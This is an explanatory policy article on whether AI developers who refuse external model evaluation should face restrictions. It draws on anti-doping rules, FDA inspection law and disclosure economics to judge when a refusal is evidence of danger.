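# Treating Refusal to Submit to Evaluation as Grounds for Restriction

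## What does it mean to restrict something because its owner refused a test?

Under a refusal rule, declining an outside test or inspection is enough to bring a restriction. The restriction can range from a delayed launch to a full ban on sale, import or use, and the authority imposing it does not first have to show that what it restricts is dangerous. Such rules exist in several fields. An athlete who will not give a urine sample loses the right to compete, and US law classes a medicine as "adulterated" if its maker keeps inspectors out of the factory. Whether developers of powerful AI models should face similar treatment is a newer question.

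The idea of restricting something because its owner refused a test arises from a gap in ordinary product law. An authority that wants to ban a product usually has to prove some harm. Officials can buy a toaster and test it, but they can't buy an AI model that its developer hasn't released. If they suspect that such a model could help someone make a pathogen, they have to test it to find out, and they can do that only if the developer agrees. If the law demands proof of danger before any restriction, a developer with something to hide can avoid restriction by refusing the test.

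### Who tests AI models, and how closely

The debate concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, modify it and study its inner workings. Some developers publish their weights, so evaluators can test those models without permission. The US government's testing centre evaluated one such open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. A refusal matters most when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

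External evaluation means testing by people who do not work for the developer. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this work. Its US counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the White House campaign to rename AI that Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Independent evaluators outside government include METR and Apollo Research.

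Much of this testing depends on developers' consent. The page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among its tasks. The centre announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically share non-public information with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results. They also rate outside scrutiny of AI as less rigorous than that of consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

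Refusal also comes in degrees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model itself into three grades:

- With black-box access, evaluators put questions to the model and read its outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
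- With white-box access, they can examine everything inside the model and retrain it for their own tests.

An evaluator's level of access also depends on what the developer discloses about training and safeguards, and on how much time the evaluator gets. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days before release and others get none; Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access raises the risk of a false negative, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability. A developer could therefore agree to a test but withhold the access needed to find the problem. Anyone who drafts a refusal rule has to decide how much access counts as submitting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice.

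### Four forms of refusal rule

Refusal rules differ mainly in what they let an authority assume. A presumption is something the law treats as true without proof. It is rebuttable if the person it hurts may disprove it, and conclusive if not. A presumption of danger treats a product as dangerous from the start. The cure is whatever step ends the restriction, which is often allowing the inspection.

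| Form | Trigger | What the law presumes | Can the owner rebut it? | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The product lacks a satisfactory test result | Safety is unproven, for every product alike | Only by taking the required test | Take the test and pass it |
| Refusal as a separate offence | The owner turns down a proper request | Nothing about danger: the refusal is itself the wrong | Danger is beside the point, but a good excuse may count | Usually none: the penalty runs its term |
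| Adverse inference | The owner withholds evidence in a dispute about the facts | The evidence would have harmed the owner's case | Yes, with other evidence | Produce the evidence before the decision |
| Deemed status | The owner blocks an inspection | The product belongs to a forbidden class | Usually not | Allow the inspection |

Approval before sale and deemed status both keep an untested product off the market. Where the law requires approval, no product can be sold until it is approved, so refusing a test leaves it unsold. Deemed status instead removes a product that was lawfully on sale until its owner refused the test, by labeling it, for example, "adulterated", whatever its actual condition.

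Sport has the best-known example of refusal as an offence. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the code that sports federations apply. The version now in force is WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021), and its successor takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia, Australia's anti-doping body. Both versions make it a violation to refuse a test "without compelling justification after notification by a duly authorized Person". A refusal therefore counts only if someone with authority made the request, the athlete knew of it, and no sufficient excuse existed. The standard ban is four years. It drops to two if an athlete who failed to give a sample can show that the failure was unintentional, and exceptional circumstances can reduce it to between two and four years in other cases. The prosecuting body must prove that the athlete refused, but not that the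 athlete took anything. The standard of proof is above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang was banned for more than four years after refusing a doping test. Officials came to his home on the night of 4 September 2018 to collect blood and urine. His federation's doping panel cleared him, but WADA appealed, and in June 2021 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) found that he had refused a test and tampered with the process. The CAS panel thought he had acted recklessly, above all by not letting the officials leave with his blood samples. It banned him for four years for the new violations and added three months because of an earlier one in 2014. None of the violations CAS found was a positive test. His case also bears on the problem of partial access, because he let the process begin but stopped it before it could produce a result.

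WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) also lets a hearing panel "draw an inference adverse to" an athlete who, after reasonable notice, refuses to appear and answer questions. Trade authorities reason similarly about exporters who withhold their records. The inference is milder than the offence of refusing a sample, because the panel can choose not to draw it and weighs it with the other evidence if it does. A plausible reason is that a panel without an athlete's testimony may still have laboratory results, messages and witnesses, but a urine sample that was refused can't be recovered later.

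### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model, M, in June. In April a government institute asks for three weeks of white-box access to find out whether M could help someone make a pathogen. The developer declines, citing trade secrets. M is harmless, but nobody outside the company can know that.

If the law requires approval before sale, M does not launch. The institute doesn't need to suspect anything, and no official has to make a finding about M. The developer may still be able to use M internally, because a rule about sale might not cover that.

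If refusal is an offence, M launches on time and the developer is penalised. A fine leaves M on sale, and a company that expects large revenue may treat it as a cost of business. Suspending the developer's licence to operate would work more like a doping ban. Neither penalty answers the question about pathogens, and admitting the evaluators in August does not undo the refusal in April.

Under an adverse-inference rule, M also launches, and nothing happens until the authority brings a case. Suppose the authority has two reports from users who got worrying answers about viruses. The reports are weak evidence alone, but a tribunal may conclude from the refusal that the institute's tests would have confirmed them. The developer can respond with its own test results. Because M is harmless, those results should look good, and M may well avoid restriction. Without any user reports, the authority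 would be asking the tribunal to decide the case on the refusal alone.

Deemed status makes M "unsafe" in law from the day of the refusal, and selling an unsafe model is illegal. This applies whatever the developer's own tests showed and whether or not M is actually safe. M loses the label once the evaluators get their three weeks, and anything they then find is treated separately.

If M is dangerous instead, the outcome changes only under the adverse inference, because the developer no longer has honest results to use in its defence. Under approval, the offence and deemed status, the outcome is the same whether or not M is dangerous, which is odd if the purpose of a refusal rule is to catch dangerous products.

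### Two justifications

One defence of refusal rules is that refusal is evidence of danger, because people with nothing to hide have little reason to turn testers away. This is an empirical claim, and it holds only to the extent that owners of dangerous things refuse more often than owners of safe ones. Where owners of safe things also have strong reasons to refuse, refusal is weak evidence of danger.

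The other defence is that refusal must cost something or nobody will submit, and it requires no view about what refusers are hiding. Let F be the penalty for failing a test and R the penalty for refusing it. Let p be the owner's own estimate of the chance of failing, and c the cost of going through the test at all. A self-interested owner submits only when

pF + c < R.

If refusing a test carries no penalty, even the owner of a perfectly safe product does better to refuse, because refusing avoids the burden of being tested. If the penalty for refusing is above zero but well below the penalty for failing, safe owners submit, and those who expect to fail refuse and take the lighter penalty. Anti-doping law sets the two penalties equal. Under WADA's 2021 Code, an intentional positive test and a deliberate refusal both normally bring a four-year ban. An athlete who is sure to fail therefore can't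 get a shorter ban by refusing, while a clean athlete who submits loses an hour and suffers some indignity.

Punishing every refusal as if it hid the worst offence is harsh on athletes who were hiding something milder. The same Code reduces the ban to three months when an athlete can show that the drug was a "substance of abuse", used out of competition and for reasons unrelated to sport. Someone who refuses a test to conceal a drug taken at a party therefore risks four years to avoid three months. The four years are a mistake under the first justification, because the refusal was evidence of something other than cheating. They make sense under the second, because if refusers could get a shorter ban for hiding something minor, any doper could refuse and claim to have taken a drug at a party.

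The Brazilian swimmer Laura Azevedo had a more sympathetic reason for refusing, as CAS recounted in *Azevedo v FINA* (case 2005/A/925). In 2003 a laboratory in Rio de Janeiro reported three banned substances in her samples. She disputed that the urine was hers, produced DNA evidence and sued. When officials picked her for another test in June 2004, she declined because the same laboratory would analyse the sample, and a witness wrote that she would agree to a test abroad. It is hard to infer much about doping from that refusal. The doping panel of FINA, the international swimming federation, still held that her objection to the laboratory gave her no right to refuse, since the laboratory was accredited and the rules presumed it competent unless she proved otherwise. Under the rules of the time, a refusal carried the same penalties as a positive test, two years for a first violation and life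 for a second. The panel counted this as her second violation and banned her for life, and she appealed to CAS.

FINA argued in the appeal that an athlete cannot decide whether and by whom she is tested. This is a sound point about incentives, because if distrust of a laboratory were a sufficient excuse, any athlete could claim it. But the rule did nothing to establish whether Azevedo had doped in 2004, and a lifetime ban is a heavy penalty to impose on one person for its effect on others. Sports tribunals have a partial answer. *CAS Sun Yang v WADA*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the panel in that case advised athletes who doubt that a test is proper to "complete the sample collection process under protest" and record their objections, so that the authority gets its sample and the athlete can still contest the test.

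People who submit to testing also benefit when refusal is penalized. WADA also punishes athletes who miss three tests, or fail three times to report their whereabouts, within twelve months. Its commentary on that rule notes that the whereabouts requirements let clean athletes "credibly claim" that they can be tested at any time, which gives the public reason to trust that they are clean. If others could refuse without penalty, a clean testing record would be weaker evidence that an athlete does not dope.

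The two justifications favour different forms of rule. If refusal matters as evidence, the rule should allow an adverse inference, whose weight varies with the circumstances and which the owner is free to answer. If refusal matters because it must be penalised, it is easier to defend a flat rule that ignores the owner's reasons, such as a separate offence or a bar on the market. Deemed status is worded as a finding about the product but works as a penalty for refusal. Evidence that some owners who refuse have safe products would therefore refute the wording, but the rule would still give owners a reason to accept testing.

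The main difficulty in applying the price argument from sport to AI is c. An athlete who gives a sample under protest loses very little. A developer that opens a model to outsiders takes on extra security work and some risk of leaking trade secrets or ways around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think that technical controls, confidentiality agreements and on-site review can contain the risk. If they are wrong and c is large, R has to be larger still before even safe developers will submit, and a developer that refuses for honest reasons bears the full R.

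## When is a refusal evidence of danger?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on how strongly a refusal points to danger. Let d be the share of models that are dangerous, x the share of their developers who refuse a test, and y the share of safe models' developers who refuse. Once a developer has refused, the probability that its model is dangerous is

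dx / [dx + (1 − d)y].

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and that 60 of their 100 developers refuse evaluation. Whether a refusal is evidence of danger then depends on how many of the developers of the 900 safe models also refuse.

| Share of safe models' developers who refuse | Refusals over dangerous models | Refusals over safe models | Probability of danger after a refusal |
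|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 40% | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| 60% | 60 | 540 | 10% |

When only 10% of the safe group refuse, a refusal raises the probability of danger from 10% to 40%. When 60% of them refuse, the probability stays at 10%, so the authority learns nothing from a refusal. The developers of dangerous models behave the same way in both cases, so an authority could not learn what a refusal means by studying them alone. Because the safe group is nine times as large, even a 10% refusal rate there produces more refusals than the dangerous group does.

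The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and a refusal multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, x/y. A ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, or a 40% probability of danger. If 40% of the safe group refuse, the ratio is only 1.5.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

An authority also has to decide what probability is high enough to act on. Let p now stand for its probability that the model is dangerous, c for the cost of restricting a safe model, and L for the harm of leaving a dangerous one free. Restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of pL. Restriction is the better choice when pL is larger than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

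p > c/(c + L).

If L is four times c, the threshold is 20%, so a refusal justifies restriction if it raises the probability to 40% but not if it raises it to 14%. With the other figures unchanged, a refusal justifies restriction as long as fewer than about 27% of the safe group refuse.

The formula also gives the range of L in which a refusal can change the decision. If L is more than nine times c, the threshold is below 10%, and the authority should restrict every untested model, whether or not its developer has refused. That amounts to requiring approval before sale. If L is less than 1.5 times c, the threshold is above 40%, and even the strongest evidence from a refusal in the table doesn't justify restriction. The upper limit of the range is always the lower limit multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1.5 shrinks the range to between six and nine times c.

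The range is higher when dangerous models are rarer. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous and the likelihood ratio is 6, a refusal changes the decision when L is between about 170 and 1,000 times c. People who expect a catastrophe far worse than 1,000 times c have an argument for testing every model that doesn't depend on refusals as evidence.

The value of c depends on the restriction. A permanent ban on a safe model eliminates all the revenue the model would have earned and all the benefit it would have brought its users. A delay that ends when the developer lets evaluators test the model does much less damage, because a developer that finds the delay too expensive can end it by agreeing to the test. It therefore takes less evidence to justify a delay than a ban.

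### Why owners of safe products might come forward

Economists have a theory of when the safe group's refusal rate should be low. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds up to 100 apples and knows the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

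Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a wider class of situations, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. His examples include a firm dealing with its regulator.

In a simple example of this process, called unravelling, models come in five equally common safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Every developer knows its model's grade and wants the authority to treat the model as favourably as possible. If a developer proves its model's grade, the authority treats the model according to that grade. If developers stay silent, the authority treats each of their models as if it had the average grade of all the models in that group.

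| Silent grades | Average grade of the silent | Who gains by disclosing, if proof is free | Who gains by disclosing, if proof costs 0.6 of a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 (ends with 3.4) and 5 (ends with 4.4) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 (ends with 2.4) |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Nobody: 2 would end with 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody | Not reached |

In the first case, proof is free. If everyone is silent, the authority treats every model as a 3, the average grade, so developers with a 4 or a 5 disclose. The average of the rest falls to 2, so developers with a 3 disclose. The average then falls to 1.5, and developers with a 2 disclose. Only developers with a 1 are left, so the authority can infer that a silent developer's model is a 1.

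Milgrom proves the general result by averaging. An owner who can reveal everything will do so rather than be judged worse than the truth, so no owner is underrated. A rational audience is right on average, so it could overrate some owners only by underrating others, and therefore no owner is overrated either. Milgrom calls the audience's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that it assumes the worst about anything the owner withholds.

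Grossman asked whether the law needs to compel disclosure if it already punishes lying, and in this setting it doesn't. By the same reasoning, where unravelling works, a refusal is strong evidence of danger but hardly anyone refuses, so a refusal rule based on that evidence would rarely apply.

AI testing differs from the apple market in who bears the loss. A buyer pays less for a box that may be empty, so the seller of a full box has a reason to prove it's full. A company that licenses a model to write software is unlikely to pay much more for proof that the model can't help someone make a pathogen, because most of that risk falls on other people. If customers don't reward the proof, the developer with the safest model gains little by offering it, and unravelling may never begin. A restriction on untested models would give that developer a reason to offer proof. Refusal would then become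 informative because of the restriction, so the authority can't assume that earlier refusals meant the same thing.

### When testing is costly

Unravelling depends on free proof and on a sufficiently sceptical audience that knows the owner is informed. In the Stanford course notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with adding a cost of disclosure, such as the expense of verification or the loss of secrets to competitors. An owner then discloses only if its quality minus this cost is at least the value the audience assigns to an owner that stays silent.

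Suppose the cost of proof is 0.6 of a grade, as in the right-hand column of the table. Those with models of grades 5, 4 and 3 still come forward in turn. But someone with a grade 2 model would end with 1.4 after proving it and gets 1.5 by staying silent, so those with grade 1 and grade 2 models all stay silent. If grade 2 is acceptable and grade 1 is not, half of the refusers have acceptable models, and their silence does not show which ones.

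As the cost of disclosure rises, more owners stay silent. In Smith's version with a continuous scale, on which every score is equally common, owners stay silent if their score is less than twice the cost above the lowest possible score. On the five-grade scale, once the cost exceeds two grades, even the owner of a grade 5 model does better to stay silent if everyone else does, since disclosure would leave it with less than the average of 3. A refusal would then carry no information, because every owner would refuse.

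With a cost of 0.6, a second outcome is also stable. Suppose the authority announces that it will treat every unsubmitted model as grade 1. A developer with a grade 2 model now gets 1.4 by submitting and 1 by staying silent, so it submits. Only developers with grade 1 models stay silent, which makes the authority's assumption correct. This is an argument for presuming danger that doesn't rely on past refusals, because the presumption can become true by leading every other developer to submit.

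The presumption of danger works only while the cost of testing is moderate. If the cost is above one grade, a grade 2 developer would end with less than 1 by submitting, so it stays silent whatever the authority assumes, and the authority treats an acceptable model as the worst kind. Whether the presumption is accurate therefore depends on how expensive the test is for developers whose models are just good enough. Smith shows that where two such outcomes exist, owners as a group prefer the one with more silence. In the example, grades 1 and 2 both do worse under the harsh presumption, and the others are unaffected.

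External evaluators also make mistakes, which changes the theory. *Disclosure under noisy information processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu) models owners whose reports reach the audience through imperfect intermediaries such as auditors and rating agencies. When the cost of disclosure is low but not zero, every owner discloses. When the cost is higher, there are two possible outcomes, in which different numbers of owners stay silent. An authority that saw many refusals could not tell from the cost alone which outcome it was in.

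Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, recounts Verrecchia's earlier result that owners withhold less when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does them more damage. If so, refusing a mature test with known error rates should be stronger evidence of danger than refusing an experimental one.

### When good products have the most to hide

The examples so far assume that disclosure costs every owner the same. Smith notes that critics often object to this assumption because disclosing good news may cost more than disclosing bad news. He divides cases by how the news affects competitors. A company has a strong reason to publish good news that is bad for its rivals, but if the news would help rivals or attract new ones, the best companies have a reason to keep quiet. He cites Wagenhofer (1990), who studied companies facing an outsider who is more likely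 to harm them the better their news is. In some of the resulting equilibria, companies disclose only middling results.

Something similar could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose the developer of a grade 5 model has an unusually good safeguard. If a test exposed it, competitors would copy it and the developer would lose the equivalent of 2.5 grades, while the other developers lose nothing by being tested. Grades 1, 2 and 5 can then all refuse and be judged by their average, 2.67. That is better for grade 5 than the 2.5 it would keep after disclosure, while grades 3 and 4 still gain by being tested. The refusers would include the safest model along with the two most dangerous. How often this happens in practice depends on how much a test reveals about the safeguard, which is partly up to the evaluator.

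Good owners may also stay silent to protect their reputations. Harbaugh and To (2005) consider an audience that already knows something about an owner. Among owners with good news, the weakest gain most from announcing it, so an announcement can make an owner look mediocre. An owner with a high reputation may therefore prefer to say nothing. Their remedy is to have a third party disclose the news or to require disclosure by law, because an owner that has no choice can't look too eager. On this account, a respected developer's refusal of a voluntary test is weak evidence of danger, and a compulsory test would benefit that developer.

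Repeated testing is another reason to be cautious about treating refusal as evidence of danger. In a model of disclosure over several periods by Bird, an economist at Tel Aviv University, disclosing once makes later silence look worse, so a good company may decide not to start. Similarly, a developer that lets evaluators examine one AI model would have to explain itself if it refused to let them examine the next. An authority might reasonably treat a first refusal differently from a refusal by a developer that has usually accepted testing, but doing so would give cautious developers a reason never to start accepting it.

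### When the owner doesn't know

The seller in Grossman's example has counted the apples, so he has information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect their company's future earnings. One of his answers, as Smith presents it, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

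The effect is large even when disclosure is free. In the five-grade example, suppose one developer in five has no test result, and that these developers' models average grade 3. If informed developers with grades 1 and 2 also stay silent, the silent group's average is about 2.08. A grade 2 developer does slightly better by staying silent and a grade 3 developer still discloses, so the unravelling stops there. A grade 1 developer is then treated as if its model were more than a full grade better than it is, because some of the silent developers really have no result to disclose.

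A developer that declines an external test is often in a different position from Dye's managers. It may be preventing a result from coming into existence, and it may not know what the result would be. Its refusal can then reveal only what it fears about the model, which weakens the Bayesian case considerably. In the earlier example, developers of safe models refuse 10% of the time. Suppose that only a quarter of developers with dangerous models know about the danger, and that this quarter refuses 60% of the time. The rest believe their models are safe, so they also refuse 10% of the time. The overall refusal rate for dangerous models is then 22.5%, and a refusal raises the probability of danger to 20%, which is exactly the threshold for restriction when L is four times c.

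A refusal should therefore count as stronger evidence of danger when the developer has already run thorough tests of its own. This gives developers some reason to avoid learning whether their systems are dangerous, a tactic that matters even more once external testing is under way.

### What people do with silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in the laboratory. A sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or sent nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Because reporting cost nothing and every sender knew the number, the theory predicts that receivers will treat silence as a 1 and that senders will report any number above 1.

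Senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones more often than the theory predicts. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

If an audience leniently treats silence as a grade of 2.2, developers with grades 1 and 2 both stay silent when disclosure is free. Their true average is 1.5, so the audience overrates them by 0.7 of a grade. A VoxEU column about the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, a written presumption against developers who refuse evaluation could similarly help officials who would otherwise judge silence too leniently.

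The experiment only partly supports that argument. Every sender had the information and no secrets to protect, so none had an honest reason for silence. Under those conditions, more suspicion is always more accurate. Elsewhere, an official who has learned to assume the worst from silence could easily be too suspicious. The finding about feedback is probably the most relevant to AI regulation. An AI regulator will see few refusals and will seldom learn whether an untested model was dangerous, so it will have little chance to correct its judgement, whether it is too suspicious or too trusting.

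Evidence from company reporting suggests that the honest reasons are common. Smith collects several field studies in which managers had the information, so ignorance can't explain their silence. Verrecchia and Weber (2006) studied contracts that companies must include in their filings with the US securities regulator but often redact in part. Investors know that the missing terms exist, so simple unravelling would predict that companies reveal them, yet they don't. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) studied managers who decline to answer questions on conference calls. They found that managers refused questions about amounts of money, places and times, and they attribute these refusals to a wish to protect commercially valuable information.

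Owners also disclose bad news more often than the theory predicts. Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), whom Smith also cites, found that standard models could not explain how often managers issue unfavourable forecasts. Managers may fear lawsuits if they conceal a problem, or want a reputation for candour. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers a more general explanation. Each owner has a private cost of disclosure, or for some a benefit, and the audience doesn't know which owners have which. This uncertainty can lead owners to reveal unfavourable news systematically. In AI testing, this means that some developers with dangerous models will accept evaluation. Even an authority that treats refusal as proof of danger should therefore wait for the results before concluding that a model is safe.

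Theory specific to AI testing is at an earlier stage. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of AI providers, evaluators and regulators. For further study, it proposes simulating a rule that would expose providers' internal test results, under which providers would choose between real disclosure and window-dressing. It reports no result for this case. For now, predictions about refusing an AI test rest mostly on models of sellers and listed companies.

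### What a regulator would need to know about refusers

The share of all developers who refuse the same request is the most useful figure and the easiest to collect. After a refusal, the probability that a model is dangerous can be no higher than the share of models that are dangerous divided by the overall refusal rate. If 10% of models are dangerous and half of all developers refuse, that probability is at most 20%, even if every developer of a dangerous model refuses. If only 15% refuse, the maximum is 67%. A refusal can therefore be stronger evidence of danger as more developers join the voluntary US testing agreements.

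To find the actual probability, the authority has to track what happens after developers refuse. Each time a developer refuses, faces a restriction and then admits the evaluators, the authority learns whether the developer was hiding something. It could estimate the probability directly from these cases, but the estimate would probably be too low, because developers with safe models have the most reason to give in, while those with dangerous ones may withdraw the product and never take the test. Forcing a random sample of refusers to be tested would avoid this bias, if the law allowed it.

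The authority should also know how much the test demanded of the developer and whether the developer was offered a less demanding one. Many developers of safe models might refuse to hand over a model's weights, but few would have a strong reason to refuse a short test through an ordinary interface. In the opening example, suppose a less demanding test cut the refusal rate among developers of safe models from 40% to 10%, without changing how often developers of dangerous models refused. The probability that a model is dangerous, given a refusal, would then rise from 14% to 40%. An evaluator can therefore make refusals more informative by asking for less, although a test with less access may also miss more. A sensible sequence is to ask for the full test, offer a version that protects the developer's secrets if the developer objects, and give most weight to a refusal of the second offer.

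The starting probability also depends on why officials chose this developer. It is the 10% that applies to all models if they pick developers at random, but higher if they ask because of worrying reports from users. When it is higher, a refusal can be weaker evidence and still be enough. At a starting probability of 15%, a refusal with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 raises the probability to 21%, just over the threshold. Officials must count the reports only once, either in the starting probability or as separate evidence.

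What a refusal reveals also depends on what the developer knew at the time and who made the decision. Internal test plans, unfinished evaluations and staff warnings would show whether the developer had grounds for concern. A refusal ordered by a government is evidence about the government's interests and may reveal nothing about the model. The authority would want the same information about developers who accepted evaluation, since a staff warning is weak evidence of danger if most developers with safe models have received one too.

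## How do drug regulators treat missing tests and refused inspections?

The law fixes the consequences of a company's refusal in advance, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seldom has to work out what a refusal means. No company may sell a new drug until it has tested the drug and FDA has approved it. Once a drug is on sale, its maker must let inspectors into the factory. If the maker keeps them out, section 501(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act deems the factory's products adulterated.

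### A ban that lasts until someone runs the tests

FDA states that, as a general rule, no one may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The application must include adequate safety tests and "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its maker claims. If a company submits nothing, the ban continues, and FDA doesn't need to find out why. The company may have discovered that the drug damages the liver, or it may have run out of money.

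Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call FDA's system approval regulation, meaning compulsory testing combined with a veto. The company tests a molecule on animals, then on people without the disease to check for basic toxicity, and then on patients to see whether it is safe and works. It sends the results to FDA, which decides whether to allow sales. FDA usually wants more evidence than companies would want for themselves, so they run more tests and follow FDA's methods closely. New drugs also earn more than old ones, so even a rich company has to worry about how FDA will treat its next application.

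FDA has less leverage once it has approved a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. FDA can still withdraw an approved drug, but taking away a medicine that patients already use is harder than refusing to approve it.

Many drug products don't need individual approval. According to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2024), 40% of the 4,819 sites making drugs for the US market made only products sold without an approved application. Most of these are over-the-counter products, such as hand sanitizer, that follow a published standard called a monograph. Because FDA doesn't approve these products before they are sold, it depends much more on inspecting the factories and their records.

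### How refusal became adulteration

Refusing an FDA inspection was an offence long before section 501(j). Foreign factories are hard to punish, but FDA can stop their goods at the border. In November 2010 it created Import Alert 99-32, a list of foreign firms that had refused inspection, according to BioSpace's *US FDA Published Brand New Import Alert Category* (2010).

FDA's *Import Alert 99-32* (2019) contains three charges. One treats a refusal as evidence that, "combined with other evidence", makes conditions in the factory appear insanitary. This is close to an adverse inference, because the refusal isn't enough alone. Another comes from a 2011 food law, which lets FDA turn food away if the foreign factory or its government doesn't admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request or by another agreed time. Officials don't have to conclude anything about the food. The drug charge rests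 on section 501(j), which Congress added in 2012 and extended to medical devices in 2017.

FDA now keeps separate lists for drug firms (Import Alert 66-79) and device firms (Import Alert 89-16). FDA's *Import Alerts Modified in the past 7 days* (2026) shows that the original alert was still in force in May 2026. For most goods, FDA does not allow a firm to get its shipments released by sending clean laboratory results.

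| Goods | What FDA concludes from a refusal | Do clean laboratory results answer the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods under the "other evidence" charge | Conditions in the factory appear insanitary | No |
| Food under the 2011 law | Nothing about the food: the refusal is enough to keep it out | No |
| Medical devices | The factory's methods and controls appear to fall short of manufacturing standards | No |
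| Drugs under section 501(j) | The drugs appear adulterated, because of the refusal | FDA doesn't rule them out, and weighs the importer's evidence case by case |

A badly run factory can still produce clean batches, so clean laboratory results from a sample don't show that the factory's conditions and controls are adequate. FDA's *Import Alert 89-16* (2025) calls such results "insufficient to overcome the appearance" of a violation. The separate alert for drug firms (FDA, 2026) has no such note. An importer may try to show that a particular shipment doesn't appear adulterated, but purity results alone probably wouldn't help, because the charge under section 501(j) is based on the refusal, not on what is in the pills.

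### What counts as refusing

Section 501(j) applies when a company "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection or "refuses to permit entry or inspection". Congress told FDA to explain these words, and FDA's current explanation is *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024). The guidance isn't binding, and its examples are not a complete list.

| Verb | Conduct that may count | Explanations FDA may accept |
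|---|---|---|
| Delay | Not agreeing to a date; leaving the investigator in a conference room without documents; producing records late | The factory runs once a month and wants the visit to fall during production; records need translating or are stored elsewhere |
| Deny | Turning the investigator away; sending staff home and claiming that nothing is in production; falsely saying that the site makes no drugs | The factory is closed for scheduled maintenance; the right staff aren't immediately available for an unannounced visit |
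| Limit | Halting production during the visit; blocking photographs or samples; handing over only some of the records | The investigator hasn't had legally required safety training; photography would harm the product |
| Refuse | Leaving areas locked; not responding to attempts to arrange a visit; not answering calls when staff are plainly at work | No examples given, though a reasonable explanation can excuse barring the investigator |

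FDA doesn't strictly separate delaying an inspection from refusing one. A company that never answers a request to schedule a visit has done both. It doesn't have to actively block the investigator, because FDA also counts "passive behavior and inaction" that keeps an investigator out.

The examples of limiting are the most detailed, probably because companies have more ways to obstruct an inspection than to prevent one. Deleting columns from a spreadsheet can count as limiting, and so can locking it so that investigators can't sort or search the data. The legal result is the same as for barring investigators from the factory. A refusal rule for AI would need a similar list of examples to cover partial access.

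The explanations that FDA says it may accept can justify changing when or how an inspection happens, but not refusing it altogether. For example, a company may require the investigator to put on sterile clothing before entering a clean area. Trade secrecy is not among these explanations. Instead, the law limits what officials may disclose afterwards and bars them from inspecting some information, including financial data, prices and most personnel files, which a company may black out in its records. These protections reduce the harm an inspection could do to a company, which makes it fairer to punish a refusal.

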